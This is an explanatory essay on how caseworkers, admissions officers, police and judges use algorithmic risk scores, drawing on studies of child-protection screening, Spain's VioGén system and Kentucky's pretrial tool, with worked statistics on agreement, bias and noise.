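| | B acts | B does not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A does not act | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A and B agree on 70 cases, but some of that agreement is due to chance. A acts on 50% of cases and B on 40%. If each picked cases at random at those rates, both would act on 20% (0.5 × 0.4) and neither would act on 30% (0.5 × 0.6), so they would agree on 50%.

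Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, A and B achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The table also roughly shows which kind of noise is present. A acts on 10 more cases than B. If that were the only difference between them, B's 40 cases would all be among A's 50, and they would disagree on 10, for a kappa of 0.8. They actually disagree on 30, so the other 20 come from different views about which cases deserve action. To find out how much of that remaining disagreement is occasion noise, someone would have to slip some of the same cases back into each worker's queue a few weeks later.

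Kappa can look surprisingly low when one answer dominates. The Chinese study compared clinicians' ratings of 99 patients with FoVOx's. Both placed the same 64 patients in the medium or high bands and the same 8 in the low band, which is 73% agreement, yet kappa was only 0.21. The clinicians had rated 73 of the patients medium or high, and the tool 82, so they would have agreed on about 66% by chance. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* compared clinicians' ratings of 84 patients with the tool's, but kept all three bands separate. Agreement was only 49%, but kappa was 0.20, almost the same as in China. The Chinese study calls its result "fair agreement", though such verbal labels have their own problems.

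Kappa stops being useful when almost every case gets the same answer. If two workers both act on 90 of 100 alerts, and each acts alone on another 5, they agree 90% of the time but their kappa is slightly below zero. An organisation should therefore look at the full table of both workers' decisions, including who acts more often, rather than a single figure.

### Does it help to show the model's confidence?

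Designers often respond to ambiguity by showing how uncertain the score is. In principle, workers then know when to rely on the score and when to rely on their own judgment.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that its confidence was low didn't help them. In other studies, people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged but were no more accurate. People also paid more attention to how often they had seen the AI be right than to its stated confidence.

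*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched their answers. But it cites medical research in which clinicians diagnosed more accurately with an AI that gave confidence scores than with one that did not.

These findings may be consistent if the effect of showing a model's confidence depends on whether the person can do better than the model on the uncertain cases. Suppose a model has low confidence in 30 of 100 cases and gets 18 of those 30 (60%) right. If low confidence prompts workers to decide those 30 cases alone, a worker who is right 75% of the time gets 22 or 23 right, and one who is right 50% of the time gets 15. Showing the model's confidence would therefore improve the first worker's results but worsen the second's. A physician examining a patient has information that the model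 lacks, whereas a volunteer in an online experiment often has no extra information.

The model's certainty may also affect how confident workers are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but the gap was only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that gap could be because those cases were easier.

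A display that improves accuracy may still do little for consistency. Staff who see a low-confidence flag are expected to use their own judgement, which is where they differ most. Colleagues are therefore likely to disagree on these cases unless the organisation also tells them what to check.

The same person might have received a different score if the developers had trained the model on slightly different data. A single model's confidence score usually leaves out this further uncertainty.

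### An admissions office with two models

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that kind of arbitrary difference affects real decisions, working with a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Applicants no longer had to submit standardised test scores, and the admissions office wanted another signal to help staff direct their attention.

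The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, including grades, courses, essays and activities. The researchers trained the first on the previous year's applicants and the second on applicants from the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate. When tested on the previous year's applicants, the first had an 86.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one, and the second had an 87.8% chance.

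Each model's estimate became a score from 1 to 10, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. Although the models were similar overall, they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Across all applicants, the scores differed by about 1.5 points on average, and disagreement was most common in the middle of the scale.

For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show. Admissions officers saw only that score and did not know which model produced it. This design avoids the ethical problem of deliberately giving applicants a worse score, because both scores were defensible and chance decided whether an applicant got the more favorable one.

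Lee and colleagues call the effect of that luck "algorithmic sensitivity". Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, it is the admission rate when officers saw the higher score minus the rate when they saw the lower one.

| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's score was higher | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.3 |
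| Second model's score was higher | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.6 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.4 |

The overall estimate was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21), so it could easily be due to chance. Admission was more common in the top two bands. Among the 3,561 applicants whom the models scored differently and whom at least one model placed in those bands, the estimate was about half a point in the wrong direction. Larger gaps between the scores did not produce larger effects either. A few results by gap size were statistically significant, but they were not all in the same direction, and one was based on about six admissions.

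Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, which would matter a lot to most of them. The experiment is good evidence that officers did not follow the score mechanically, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference.

### Did the officers correct the scores or ignore them?

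An encouraging interpretation is that experienced officers took the score seriously but recognised when it didn't match the file. They may instead have barely used it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

They note that admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score and take this as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were built to predict admissions, so the same pattern would appear even if the officers had never looked at the scores.

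The size of the gaps offers a slightly better test. If officers gave the score real weight and ignored only small differences, a gap of five or six points should have affected their decisions. There was no consistent sign that it did, which favours the interpretation that officers gave the score little weight, although only 626 applicants had gaps that large. There would also have been no effect if officers had corrected every misleading score, however large the error.

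The office's procedures support the same conclusion. It presented the score as a rough guide to which files to read first, and did not automatically admit or reject anyone because of it. The officers also had most of the information the models used, plus recommendation letters that the models lacked, so an officer who had read the whole file had little to learn from the score. Allegheny's screeners have more reason to let their score influence them, because it summarises county records that they may not have time to read.

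A follow-up experiment could settle this by hiding the score for a random third of applicants. If officers made the same decisions in the same time without it, they were giving it little weight. If their decisions changed, they had been using the score, and the finding that it didn't matter which model produced it would be more impressive. Either result would reassure applicants about arbitrary scores, but the university would presumably want to know whether its tool has any effect.

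The study does not show how much officers agreed with one another. Two officers whose decisions were unaffected by the score could still disagree on half the applicants.

### Consistent and wrong

Spanish police officers rarely change the risk level that software assigns in domestic violence cases, but their agreement alone is not enough to judge how often the software is right.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate inconsistency from systematic error with a formula in which bias is the average error and noise is the spread of judgements around their average:

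mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a family's true risk is 20% and the score wrongly puts it at 50%. Three workers who all accept the score have no noise and a bias of 30 points, so their mean squared error is 900. Three others ignore the score and estimate 10%, 20% and 30%. They disagree more, but their average is correct and their mean squared error is about 67, so they are far more accurate than the first three.

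Consistency still has value of its own, because two families in the same situation should not be treated differently depending on who answers the phone. A mistake that everyone makes is also easier to correct once somebody finds it, since changing one rule or model fixes it for everyone. But agreement between staff won't help anyone find the mistake, and may discourage them from looking.

Mistakes that staff share can also carry over into the next model if it is trained on their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting* (Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues, 2024) examines a specialist lender whose underwriters decided loan applications by hand. An algorithm trained on those decisions treats them as correct, so Sachan and colleagues argue that lenders should audit the decisions for consistency before investing in AI. Their method combines the evidence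 in each application to estimate how strongly it supports each possible decision, then compares that estimate with the underwriter's decision.

An audit like this can identify an underwriter who approved a loan that colleagues would normally have refused. It is less likely to catch a mistake that all of them made, because that mistake would look like the lender's normal practice. If every underwriter had been too harsh on self-employed applicants, for example, their decisions would look consistent. To discover the error, the lender would need evidence from outside those decisions, such as how similar borrowers fared with another lender that accepted them.

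## Can child protection staff use a score that comes without reasons?

Finding a mistake that a whole team shares requires evidence from outside the team's own decisions. In child protection, researchers have obtained some by linking hotline staff's choices to children's later hospital visits. They have also studied a software fault that displayed wrong scores on some screens. The staff in these studies saw a score from 1 to 20 without reasons, and most of the evidence suggests that they used it sensibly. It is less clear that understanding the score helped them much in doing so.

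### What appeared on the screen

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Before the county had its tool, screeners could look up a family's history but had little guidance on how to weigh it, and the county could not tell whether they had done so. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, add that screeners almost never learned what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

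Screeners run the tool after reviewing the report and the family's history. The highest-risk referrals go to investigation unless a supervisor approves closing the case, and the investigators who visit the family never see the score.

Two western counties later gave similar scores to teams instead of individual screeners. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial in one of the largest counties in Colorado. Haim and Vaithianathan studied the county with the model and screening teams described earlier. The three displays differed in what they showed alongside the score.

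| | Allegheny County | Colorado trial county | Haim and Vaithianathan's county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener, with a supervisor's review | A team of about five | A lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
| Score shown | The highest among the children | Every child's, with the highest emphasised | One for the referral |
| Shown with it | A label instead of the number for some high- and low-risk referrals | The predicted chance of removal within two years | A colour from green to red and a band from "very low" to "very high" |
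| Recommended action | Only with a high-risk or low-risk label | None | None |
| Reasons for the score | None | None | None described |

The Colorado display came closest to preventing staff from mistaking a rank for a probability. It showed the chance of removal in a corner of the screen, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Staff knew that the risk rose steeply at the top of the 1 to 20 scale, but they seem to have discussed only the scores and never the percentages.

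### A randomised trial in Colorado

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, three or four teams went through the new reports. Someone read out the caller's account, colleagues looked up the family's history, and then one team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores shown or not, and they kept that assignment if someone reported them again. Staff did not have to use the scores, but they wrote them down in at least 73% of the cases where the tool was available.

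Removals and repeat reports are a poor test of whether children are safer, because they depend partly on how closely officials and neighbours watch a family. Hospital visits depend less on this scrutiny, so Grimon and Mills then obtained hospital records from across the state. They combined six kinds of visit that researchers associate with abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into a single index of harm.

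| | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.068 |
| Admissions coded as maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| Average on the harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |

The average fell by about a tenth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and children who did not. Injury admissions fell by 21%, though a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, which is encouraging, but none of the changes was significant at the usual 5% level.

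The improvement in the index may depend on very few children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score kept about 20 children out of the worst 1%, a comparison they had not registered in advance. Children in the worst 1% were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. If roughly 2,300 children were in the group with access, and 20 of them each avoided five standard deviations of harm, the group's average would fall by about 0.04 standard deviations, which is most of the effect. Preventing severe harm to 20 children would be a great success, but the study needs repeating because its result may depend on so few.

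The evidence on disparities is weaker still. Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, had more harmful hospital visits than other children. Access to the score appeared to shrink these gaps by 50% to 80%, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error involving a statistical command.

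They also found that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black. With the tool, the rates were similar. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

### The teams didn't follow the score

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had access to the score, and in both groups a child's score made almost no difference to the rate. This is partly because the law ties the decision to the new allegation, which the model does not use. A visit may also add little when staff already know the family well, and the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

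Teams with the score did choose different children to investigate, though. Grimon and Mills looked at the families that teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment means that the children in both groups started at similar risk, and an investigation can't have affected those who never had one. If the uninvestigated children in one group fare better, that group's teams must have been better at identifying families who could safely be left alone. Those children did fare slightly better when teams had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, although this difference too falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Investigators sent by teams with the score found an injured child about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for teams without it.

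The teams' notes contain some evidence of how this happened. Teams that saw the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider what had changed. That is plausible, but the change in discussion was subtle. A program that used a discussion's topics to predict whether the team had seen a score was only slightly more accurate than chance.

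Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score strictly and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favour the algorithm, children would have fared no better than they did under teams that had the score. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did without the score.

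### The explanations that nobody tested

Grimon and Mills had also planned to test explanations. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record their plans for trials, listed four groups of teams, which would see nothing, a score, an explanation, or both. The explanation would show which facts had raised or lowered the score and by roughly how much. Teams would also get a "sandbox" in which they could change a fact and see how the score changed. Some Allegheny screeners improvised something similar by rerunning their tool with altered details.

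The score with an explanation was meant to be the main treatment. According to a September 2022 update to the registry, the partner agency asked the researchers to compare only showing a score with showing none, because of feasibility constraints. Teams did get a chart of how often children with each score had been removed in the past, but this explains the scale, not why a particular child got a given score. The trial is therefore decent evidence that a score without reasons can help, but it doesn't show whether reasons would have helped more. According to the registry entry, the researchers expected the extra groups to be too small for firm conclusions anyway.

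### A score in the morning but not the afternoon

Haim and Vaithianathan's results suggest that the effect of a score can be small and short-lived. The county they studied introduced its tool in December 2021, but a technical constraint limited the score to morning screening sessions. Teams had an hour to discuss up to four referrals, and most members did this work only a few times a month. The county asked teams to treat the score as one more piece of information.

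Haim and Vaithianathan analyzed about 130,000 observations, each of one child in one referral, and concluded that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals. It also shifted some cases to a less intrusive assessment. They found no matching increase in investigations of high-risk families, and the effects faded over time even though staff consulted the tool more often. Staff may have learned from the score, or they may have kept opening the tool but paid less attention to it. The model's accuracy may also have declined.

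The study is weaker than its size suggests. Its abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the tool arrived with the change in afternoon decisions. But the researchers report in their limitations that they couldn't make this comparison, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period. The main estimates also use far fewer observations, between about 6,800 and 22,800. In the larger set, the tool's availability lowered the rate for the lowest-risk referrals by roughly four to six percentage points, but the estimate with the most controls could be due to chance.

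Morning and afternoon teams also differed from the start. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of their cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The raw difference is therefore in the opposite direction from the main finding, which depends on statistical adjustments for other differences between the sessions.

Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the coloured bands affected decisions, by comparing referrals just above and just below each boundary, which have nearly the same predicted risk but different colours. Most boundaries made no difference, but crossing from orange to red made both screening in and a formal investigation more likely. This suggests that some teams treated red as a recommendation, even though the county had not made one. With four boundaries and more than one outcome tested, a single effect could be a coincidence,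 but a county could easily check for one before choosing its colours.

### When the computer got the score wrong

In the first version of Allegheny's tool, some live database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier referrals could be scored as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. Because the county disclosed the problem, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the score that screeners saw with the one they should have seen.

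At the time, referrals with a high enough predicted risk of placement carried a "mandatory" label, though a supervisor could still approve closing the case. Staff screened in 66% of all the referrals with this label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They dealt better with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these decisions, as the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated referrals that staff screened in, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

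When the score was miscalculated, screeners still had the caller's account, which the model never uses, and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned to read such records before the tool existed.

Screeners could produce these results without noticing that the score is wrong. Someone who hears a worrying call and then reads about five earlier referrals will probably send an investigator whatever the score. That decision will match the correct score better than the displayed one because the screener's judgment and the correct score are based on the same history. The results usefully show that staff did not depend on the score, but not whether they could tell a good score from a bad one.

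Staff did not ignore the tool either. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The rate was about the same whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the score itself had caused the increase, referrals with badly understated scores should not have shown it. Having the tool may have led screeners to read the records more carefully, much as Grimon and Mills suggest that the score redirected attention in Colorado. Large errors were uncommon, though, so the pattern is only suggestive.

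It is unclear whether reasons would have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have spotted the fault if the display had listed the facts behind the score. But screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. If the list had then shown "no earlier referrals", they would have missed the information that protected these families.

### Did the tool widen the racial gap or narrow it?

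Two studies of race in Allegheny's decisions reached conclusions that sound contradictory. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that workers narrowed the algorithm's gap between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. Rittenhouse and her co-authors found that the tool itself reduced disparities.

Both findings can be right, because the studies compare the same decisions with different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared them with what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made before and after the county introduced the tool, using more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020. Their difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the gap between referrals involving Black and white children.

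| How the county decides | Gap in screen-in rates (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without the tool | 10.9 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Workers with the tool | 8.9 | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Workers with the tool | 9 | Cheng and colleagues |
| The algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 20 | Cheng and colleagues |

The two estimates for workers with the tool almost match, partly by luck, since the samples differ. But the table shows how a tool can narrow the gap in practice even though following its recommendations alone would widen it. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the algorithm alone is purely theoretical because the county never meant to use the tool without people, but it is still the relevant comparison for any agency considering making the score binding.

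*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by Cheng's team, gives an example of how workers may have narrowed the gap. One worker explains that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A model that counts past contact with the authorities may still give such a prison record some weight, and families whom officials have watched more closely will tend to have more of these records.

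Much of the tool's effect seems to come from the high-risk default, a rule that requires a supervisor's approval. Such a rule can change decisions without anyone understanding the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell by 19% overall, or by 46% after accounting for the type of case and the family's score. In the top tenth of scores, where most referrals fall under the high-risk rule, it fell by 83%. The main reason appears to be that staff began to investigate more high-risk white families. A fairer ratio can therefore mean more investigations for one group rather than fewer for the other.

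A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that families were better off, and the 2023 paper takes no position on whether they were. The abstract of the journal version, Rittenhouse (2026), reports that an analysis of false positives and false negatives suggests welfare improved for both Black and white children.

Many of these researchers have ties to the tools. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built Allegheny's tool under contract to the county, as they disclose in their paper with Rittenhouse. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon sessions. Her research centre developed the Colorado tool. Grimon and Mills did not, but the centre supplied them with the scores and random assignments for their trial, which is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. None of these people co-wrote Cheng and colleagues' paper.

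The favourable results still deserve weight despite these ties. Random assignment limits how much anyone can tilt a trial, and the developers had no access to the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used. But researchers make many choices about which outcomes to combine and which cases to exclude, and two of Grimon and Mills's earlier findings disappeared when they corrected such choices or the calculations behind them. One was the significant result on disparities. The other was that teams with the tool tended to investigate fewer high scorers, which no longer held once they excluded 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never used the tool. A trial by people with no connection to the developers would be especially useful.

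### Understanding the score or knowing something else?

Staff in Colorado did understand that the score summarised only a family's past and left out what the new report alleged. They worked through examples before the trial. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A family with a long history and a high score should be left alone if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect. Supervisors still remembered this limit of the score at the end of the trial. Staff can learn it without statistics, but it does not explain why a particular child scored 19, and the display did not show that either.

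The case for giving staff information independent of the model is stronger. In all three counties, staff knew what the caller had alleged, which was not an input to the model. Allegheny's screeners coped with wrong scores because they had the call and the correct records. An explanation of those scores would have contained the same faulty data. However, Kawakami and colleagues later found in interviews that screeners did not know which data went into the score.

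The two are hard to separate, however, because workers need to know what a score omits to judge when to rely on other information. The number itself may also matter less than it seems, since Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number would have worked simply by drawing attention to the family's history. A reminder to check that history was apparently not enough, though. For 11% of the Colorado children assigned to have a score, staff tried to open it but found it temporarily unavailable, and these children fared about as well as those in the comparison group.

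If independent information makes a bare score safe, the results may not apply to workers who have less of it. A fraud analyst who sees mostly the facts the model uses has fewer ways to catch its mistakes. Newer child protection staff may also be less able to catch mistakes if they never learned to judge a file without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced.

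The same study found that senior workers were far more likely to investigate, even at the same score and in otherwise similar cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this kind of difference level noise, and giving everyone the same score did not remove it.

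## When do police officers and judges follow a score, and when do they overrule it?

Child protection staff in Allegheny County often went against a score that came without reasons. Spanish police officers, who see a risk level for each woman who reports domestic violence, rarely overrule it. American judges have overruled their tools so often that some of those tools barely changed who went to jail. These groups have different information about a case, but they also face different consequences for disagreeing with the software.

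### How a Spanish officer gets a risk level

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to assess and track cases of men's violence against current or former partners. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police.

When a woman reports an assault, an officer interviews her and fills in a form, also using witness accounts and police records. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version that the ministry introduced in 2019. The officer marks each of its 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, as present or not.

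The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level. The developers published the cut-offs for the previous version. In that version, a total of up to 9.353 meant "unappreciated" (negligible) risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium and up to 45.284 high, and any higher total meant extreme risk. A woman with a total of 21 was therefore rated low risk, and one more indicator with a weight of 1 would have moved her to medium.

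The risk level determines how the police protect the woman. At the lowest levels, she mostly gets follow-up calls. At higher levels, the police patrol near her home and monitor the man's movements. At the extreme level, they can protect her around the clock. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. The judge and prosecutor also receive the form and the level, so one score can influence two decisions.

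### What a 95% acceptance rate leaves out

Officers keep the assigned level in about 95% of cases. Eticas takes that figure from a 2014 publication, which predates the 2019 form, but officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for a 2024 investigation that The Star republished. The percentage alone isn't enough to support Eticas's conclusion that officers are delegating their judgement to the software, though they may be.

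The share of risk levels that officers keep doesn't show whether they change the right ones. Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and in 50 cases know something serious that the form leaves out. If they raise the level in exactly those 50 cases, they make no mistakes. If they instead raise 50 others at random, they miss every case where they knew something serious, yet they still keep 95% of the levels, the same share as before.

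The figure also counts some disagreement as agreement. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot lower it, so the record looks the same as if the officer had agreed. Officers can also influence the level before they see it. An officer who is worried about a woman may mark a doubtful indicator as present, which raises her total without an override, while one who doubts her story may mark it as absent.

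Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher whom the Times interviewed, suggested that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. That would supply the missing evidence on whether officers defer to the software or agree with it. They would be deferring if they often chose "high" on their own and then accepted "low", and agreeing if their own choices already matched the software's 95% of the time.

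### Were 55 of 98 victims scored too low?

The Times also examined judicial reviews of 98 homicides of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. In 55 of them (56%), the software had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

However, the bottom two levels accounted for 83% of active cases when the Times reported. If the levels were unrelated to homicide, about 81 of the 98 victims would have been in those two levels, rather than 55. By this rough comparison, men killed women at the higher levels nearly four times as often as women at the lower ones, even though the police were protecting women at the higher levels more closely. The true ratio could be quite different, because the homicides date from 2010 to 2022 and the mix of levels changed over that period. The ministry adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer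 was a different partner.

Homicide is also so rare that nearly every warning of it will be false, whether it comes from a score or an officer's intuition. The ministry told the Times that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. The 2019 form includes a separate homicide scale, for which Eticas cites a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 19%. Those three figures are consistent only if about a tenth of the developers' sample were homicide cases. At a base rate of 0.03%, the same scale would flag 40% of women who report violence, and about one in 1,600 of those flagged would later be killed.

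Repeat violence is common enough to be a better test. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The two levels are in the right order, but "negligible" is a poor name for an 8% risk.

To show that officers deferred wrongly, one would need cases in which they ignored evidence against the software's risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a possible case. In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported her husband to the police. She had recordings of him saying that they would all end up dead, and she reported that he had slapped their six-year-old. The officer's report put the risk at low. Partly because of that estimate, a judge refused to bar the husband from seeing their two daughters. Seven months later the husband killed both girls.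 The officer apparently did not change the level despite an explicit threat, although the software's total may already have included that threat.

Lobna Hemid's death in 2022 looks more like a failure to gather evidence. VioGén rated her at low risk, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours told the Times that the police had not interviewed them, and according to a police report, she was tired and wanted to go home. The officer who accepted her risk level was relying on answers that the police themselves had collected, so permission to override it would not have helped unless someone had first interviewed the neighbours.

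### The ministry's defence and the audit's criticism

The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has reduced violence against women, and says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. But much else changed after 2007, including the courts, the law and women's willingness to report. Eticas notes that researchers can't ethically test the tool's effect by leaving a control group of women unassessed. The evidence for the tool's accuracy is stronger. A study by the developers, which AlgorithmWatch cites, found that the tool had a 66% to 80% chance of ranking a woman who was attacked again above one who wasn't.

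Eticas objects that nearly all such studies come from people who built the system or work for the ministry. The ministry never gave the auditors access to its data, so they relied on public homicide records, interviews with 31 women who had gone through the system, and a survey of seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock straight after an assault, and 35% never learned their risk level. Eticas acknowledges that the sample is not representative, but the complaints matter because the whole calculation depends on the answers to the questionnaire.

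Another criticism is that the developers chose the cut-offs partly so that the number of women at each level would fit the resources available to protect them. The "low" rating an officer sees therefore reflects staffing as well as danger. Eticas goes further and says that budget cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. That would be true only if someone reset the cut-offs after each budget cut, and the ministry says that the current system's cut-offs don't change while it is in use.

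The audit has weaker evidence for its claim that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to murdered women who had no children. Its data recorded whether each woman had received protection, not her score. Six of 21 women without children had received protection, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. Judges' decisions could account for that difference, and with so few women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

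### What changed in 2025

The overhaul consisted of new software and rules for using it. The software, VioGén 2, had been running since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. Spain's Interior Ministry issued the rules in January 2025, in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), and they took effect on 30 June. Officials said they had planned the update long before, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another republished Times report.

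The instruction abolishes the "negligible" risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The old name was inaccurate, according to the instruction, because some women rated at that level later suffered serious assaults. "Low" now means the risk expected for an average woman in a specific population of victims, allowing for some additional risk factors. An officer who doesn't know this could easily assume that a woman rated "low" is safer than most women who come to the police.

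Under the ministry's rules, the police must reassess a low-risk woman within 60 days if a court has protective measures in force, and within 90 days if not. Spain's Ministry of Equality describes a review every three months for women at the old negligible level, so many of them have a new label but a similar schedule. Eticas gave the old interval for low risk as 60 days. If that was still the rule in 2025, a low-risk woman without court measures may now wait a month longer for reassessment.

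Officers still can't lower a level. The instruction gives the officer the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but its detailed rules allow officers only to raise a level, and only because of signs that the form doesn't capture. The measures for each level are compulsory. These rules make sense if the worst mistake is to leave a woman unprotected, but nobody on the case can correct a level that is too high, even when the extra patrols would do more good for somebody else.

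The new labels have not ended the dispute. Madrid's regional government says that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had been rated low risk. It wants the ministry to review the questionnaires. Four deaths are too few to judge a national system by. The low level also now includes cases that would once have been rated negligible, so more victims will fall into it even if the software is no less accurate.

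### Kentucky's judges returned to their habits

After an arrest, American judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. They often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. Since June 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The same policy recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

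In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied the effect of risk assessment using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who went home before trial rose only slightly. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, even that small change faded as judges returned to their earlier practice. The extra releases also came with more missed court dates and new arrests.

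A tool can change bail decisions a lot without much change in how many defendants are jailed. Some defendants who no longer had to post money would have found the money anyway, and others stayed in jail for different reasons.

A 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that judges were more likely to overrule a moderate score from the tool and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. But a statewide gap can also appear if judges in counties with more Black defendants reject more recommendations for all defendants. Stevenson's paper found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends between regions.

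### Is it the prediction or the recommendation?

Kentucky's policy also made it possible to separate predictions of what a defendant will do from the recommendations that usually accompany them about how the judge should respond. Judges could already see the predictions before June 2011, and the policy added the recommendations.

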